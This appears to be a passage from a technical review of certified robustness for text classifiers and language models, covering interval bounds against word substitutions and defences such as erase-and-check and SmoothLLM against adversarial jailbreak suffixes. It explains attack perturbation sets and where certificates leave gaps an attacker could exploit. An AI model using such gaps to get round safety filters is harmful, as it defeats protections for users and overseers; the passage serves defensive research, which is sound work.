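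The lists of allowed replacements depend only on the original text, so replacing one word never changes the options for another. A single box can therefore enclose all versions of the text. For each number in a word's vector, the box spans the lowest to the highest value among the word and its replacements. Jia and colleagues compare an attacker who replaces words to the uniform attacker, who may change every pixel slightly.

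The box also contains vectors that belong to no word. Suppose vectors have two numbers, with "film" at (0, 1) and "movie" at (1, 0). The box is the square between (0, 0) and (1, 1). A neuron that adds the two numbers outputs 1 for both words, but its interval runs from 0 to 2. To reduce this error, Jia and colleagues transform each vector with a trainable layer before computing the intervals, so that training can adjust the vectors to fit boxes more closely. Without this layer, they certified at most 52.2% of the validation reviews.

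The table gives their results for a convolutional network on 1,000 IMDB reviews.

| Training | Correct under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly replaced words | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

With interval training, the certificates missed at most 0.8% of the reviews on which the network was robust, but clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. Certifying all 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack took over three hours.

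A simpler defence would give similar words the same vector, so that replacing one with another had no effect. But all the words in a chain of similar words would then share a vector, even if the first and last were not similar. Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 words in a vocabulary of 50,000 would share a single vector, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### At most t replaced words

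Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, limit the attacker to t replaced words or t mistyped characters. They take each text with one replacement and move it directly away from the original in vector space, to t times its distance. The convex hull of these points and the original contains every text with up to t replacements. For t = 2, a text with two replacements is the midpoint of two of these points, one for each replacement. A box around all the allowed texts would let every word change at once, as it does for scattered pixels.

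Over this hull, the most that a first-layer neuron can fall is t times the largest drop from any single replacement. As with the simpler convex set for scattered pixels, this can be looser than a box. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, compute the exact minimum of a linear bound instead. They go through the text word by word and store g(i, j), the lowest value after i words with j replacements:

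g(i, j) = min(g(i − 1, j) + a_i, g(i − 1, j − 1) + b_i).

Here a_i is the original word's contribution and b_i is the lowest contribution of any replacement. The minimum of g at the end of the text, over j from 0 to t, equals the result of the top-t rule for pixels.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen note that their version of the top-t bound also works for text if each word's vector doesn't depend on the neighbouring words, but they tested it only on images.

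Short texts also allow an exhaustive check. In SST, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, no test sentence had more than 5,136 versions with up to three replaced words, or 1.4 million with up to three typos. Huang and colleagues ran every version through the classifier. The results for three typos were as follows:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct under attack | Correct on every version |
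|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The adversarially trained network looked slightly more robust under attack than the interval-trained one, but it got at least one altered version wrong for about two-thirds of the sentences where the attack had found no errors. The two networks differed much less when three words were replaced. The adversarially trained network was correct on every version of 74.6% of sentences, compared with 76.5% for the interval-trained network.

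Xu and colleagues verified a small transformer on SST sentences with up to six replaced words.

| Training and bounds | Clean | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 6 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, interval bounds | 82.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Ordinary, linear bounds | 82.0% | 65.0% | 51.2% | 44.5% | 38.7% |
| Certified, interval and linear bounds | 78.5% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 77.4% |

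Interval bounds give the same results for one replaced word as for six, probably because a box cannot express a limit on the number of replacements. Linear bounds can use the limit, so they prove much more when few words change. After certified training, the limit hardly matters because nearly every sentence that withstands one replacement also withstands six. Jia and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their attacks, which either succeeded with a couple of replacements or failed altogether.

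These networks were small. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) gives no interval result for BERT, a deeper transformer, because the intervals grow exponentially with depth and become useless. The paper's own smoothing method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews. Smoothing can also reduce accuracy. SAFER, an earlier smoothing method, gained some robustness, but its clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% because its random replacements connected many unrelated words.

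### Added words and erase-and-check

Word-replacement certificates assume that the attacker wants to preserve the meaning of the text. Someone trying to get forbidden instructions from a chatbot doesn't need to disguise the changes, and some attacks append a string of gibberish longer than the request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) addresses such attacks with erase-and-check, a procedure built around a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe.

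The attacker starts with a harmful prompt P and adds up to d tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens can be anything, but their positions depend on the perturbation set:

- Suffix: all the added tokens come after P.
- Block: the added tokens form one contiguous sequence, anywhere in P or at its end.
- Scattered: the added tokens can be anywhere, together or apart.

The attacker may not delete or replace any of P's own tokens in any of these sets.

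A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion three-token suffixes, too many to try. But the defender can undo an addition by erasing it. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the received prompt and on every shortened version that the attack pattern allows. For suffixes, it erases up to d tokens from the end. For blocks, it erases each contiguous sequence of up to d tokens, and for scattered tokens, it erases each set of up to d tokens. If the filter flags any version, the procedure labels the received prompt harmful.

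Suppose the filter flags P, and the attacker turns P into Q by adding at most d tokens. Erasing those tokens from Q gives P again, so P is one of the versions the procedure checks. The procedure therefore labels Q harmful, whatever the added tokens are. If the filter's answers are partly random, the procedure is at least as likely to label Q harmful as the filter alone is to flag P.

The certified accuracy on harmful prompts is therefore the filter's accuracy on those prompts before any attack. Kumar and colleagues measured 92% for Llama 2, a general language model that they instructed to act as a filter, and 100% for DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task. These figures hold for all three attack patterns and any d, whereas certified accuracy against pixel changes falls as the attacker can change more pixels. The DistilBERT result comes from only 120 test prompts,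 so the true miss rate on similar prompts could still be about 2.5%.

Erasing makes a large difference for DistilBERT. When Kumar and colleagues attacked the filter alone, adding 12 tokens reduced its detection rate from 100% to zero.

A vote over the shortened versions would give a much weaker guarantee. The attacker may control the filter's answer for every version that still contains part of the suffix. Kumar and colleagues prove that a procedure that erases up to d tokens and needs a majority of "harmful" labels can certify a suffix of at most d/2 tokens. Erase-and-check needs only one "harmful" label because its guarantee covers only harmful prompts.

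The certificate doesn't guarantee that harmless prompts are accepted. A filter that flagged every prompt would have 100% certified accuracy but be useless. The certificate also doesn't prevent an attacker from making a harmless prompt look harmful. Kumar and colleagues argue that users have no reason to get their own prompts rejected. This seems right for someone typing a request, but less so when the prompt includes other people's text, such as an email or a web page.

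### How many versions to check

The number of shortened versions depends heavily on where the attacker may add tokens. Suppose the received prompt has 20 tokens, including up to three that the attacker added. There are 3 suffixes to erase if the added tokens must be at the end, 20 + 19 + 18 = 57 blocks if they must be next to each other, and 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,350 sets of tokens if they can be anywhere.

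| Where the added tokens may be | Up to 3 tokens | Up to 6 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 3 | 6 |
| One block | 57 | 105 |
| Scattered | 1,350 | 60,459 |

Every extra version the filter checks is another chance for a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless versions, independently of each other, a harmless 20-token prompt would be rejected 0.3% of the time with the suffix check, 5.5% with the block check and 74% with the scattered check. In practice the errors are not independent, because the versions share most of their words. Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT to accept shortened harmless prompts.

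They tested DistilBERT on 120 harmless prompts, using one graphics card.

| Attack pattern | Tokens erased, up to | Harmless prompts accepted | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 10 | 98.3% | 0.28 |
| Block | 30 | 98.3% | 0.30 |
| Scattered | 2 | 100% | 0.32 |
| Scattered | 4 | 100% | 4.59 |
| Scattered | 6 | 99.2% | 28.11 |

For suffixes of up to 30 tokens, DistilBERT accepted over 98% of harmless prompts and Llama 2 over 97%. The suffix check should take less time than the block check because it runs only some of the prompt versions that the block check runs. DistilBERT was up to 20 times faster than Llama 2 on suffixes and up to 40 times faster on blocks. With Llama 2, Kumar and colleagues stopped at blocks of 12 tokens and scattered sets of three because both accuracy and speed were getting worse.

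These times are shorter than they would be for typical documents because the prompts were short. Harmless prompts averaged about 14 tokens, so raising the maximum block length from 10 to 30 tokens added almost no work. The times for scattered tokens work out to roughly three or four milliseconds per version. At that speed, a 200-token prompt would take about two seconds for blocks of up to three tokens, which produce 597 versions, and more than an hour for three scattered tokens, which produce 1.3 million.

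Even a perfect filter would leave some false alarms. "Write a guide to preventing identity theft" becomes a harmful request if "preventing" is erased. If the filter flags the shorter prompt, the block and scattered checks must reject the longer one, because an attacker could have produced it by adding a word. Kumar and colleagues used ChatGPT to write their harmless prompts, on subjects such as solar energy and Marie Curie. Few of these are likely to become harmful when a word is erased, so the measured acceptance rates may be higher than real users would see.

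Checking fewer versions saves time but removes the certificate. With a random 30% of the suffix versions, DistilBERT still detected more than 90% of attacked prompts, in under 0.03 seconds per prompt.

### Guarantees for language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent guarantees cover different perturbation sets, and some depend on assumptions about the attack. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses smoothing to certify language models against synonym replacement. It groups the randomly altered texts by meaning and discards those that have drifted too far. It reports larger certified bounds and less computation than earlier methods. This kind of filtering needs its own proof, because discarding noisy copies can make a smoothing certificate false, as in the example with Gaussian noise.

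*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) covers edits to a limited number of the tokens that carry the prompt's meaning, wherever they appear. It follows randomized ablation and gives a classifier only a few of these tokens at a time. Suppose there are 50 such tokens and a simple majority of the classifier's votes decides the result. If the classifier is given ten tokens at a time, even a unanimous vote can cover at most three edits. To cover 20 edits, it could be given only one token at a time, which is rarely enough to recognise a harmful request. Erase-and-check can cover a 20-token suffix by checking 20 shortened versions of the prompt, but it doesn't cover changes to the original words.

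*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) analyses SmoothLLM against suffix attacks only. SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a vote on the model's responses. The analysis assumes that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k characters of the suffix have changed, then calculates the chance that the vote blocks the attack. This is more realistic than earlier work, which assumed ε = 0. But a certificate has to cover every suffix in the perturbation set, including any that still work after k changes. The analysis also assumes that the attacker does not adapt the suffix to the altered copies.

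*Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) certifies robustness to random changes to a prompt. The certificate is useful for accidental variations in wording, but an attacker can look for the rare change that a random sample would miss.

All these guarantees concern a label or the success of a particular kind of attack. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that process images as well as text, says that certification works most naturally for individual components such as image encoders. Certifying how a whole model follows instructions and generates text remains difficult. Each generated token becomes part of the input for the next, so a proof would have to follow every change through the whole response.
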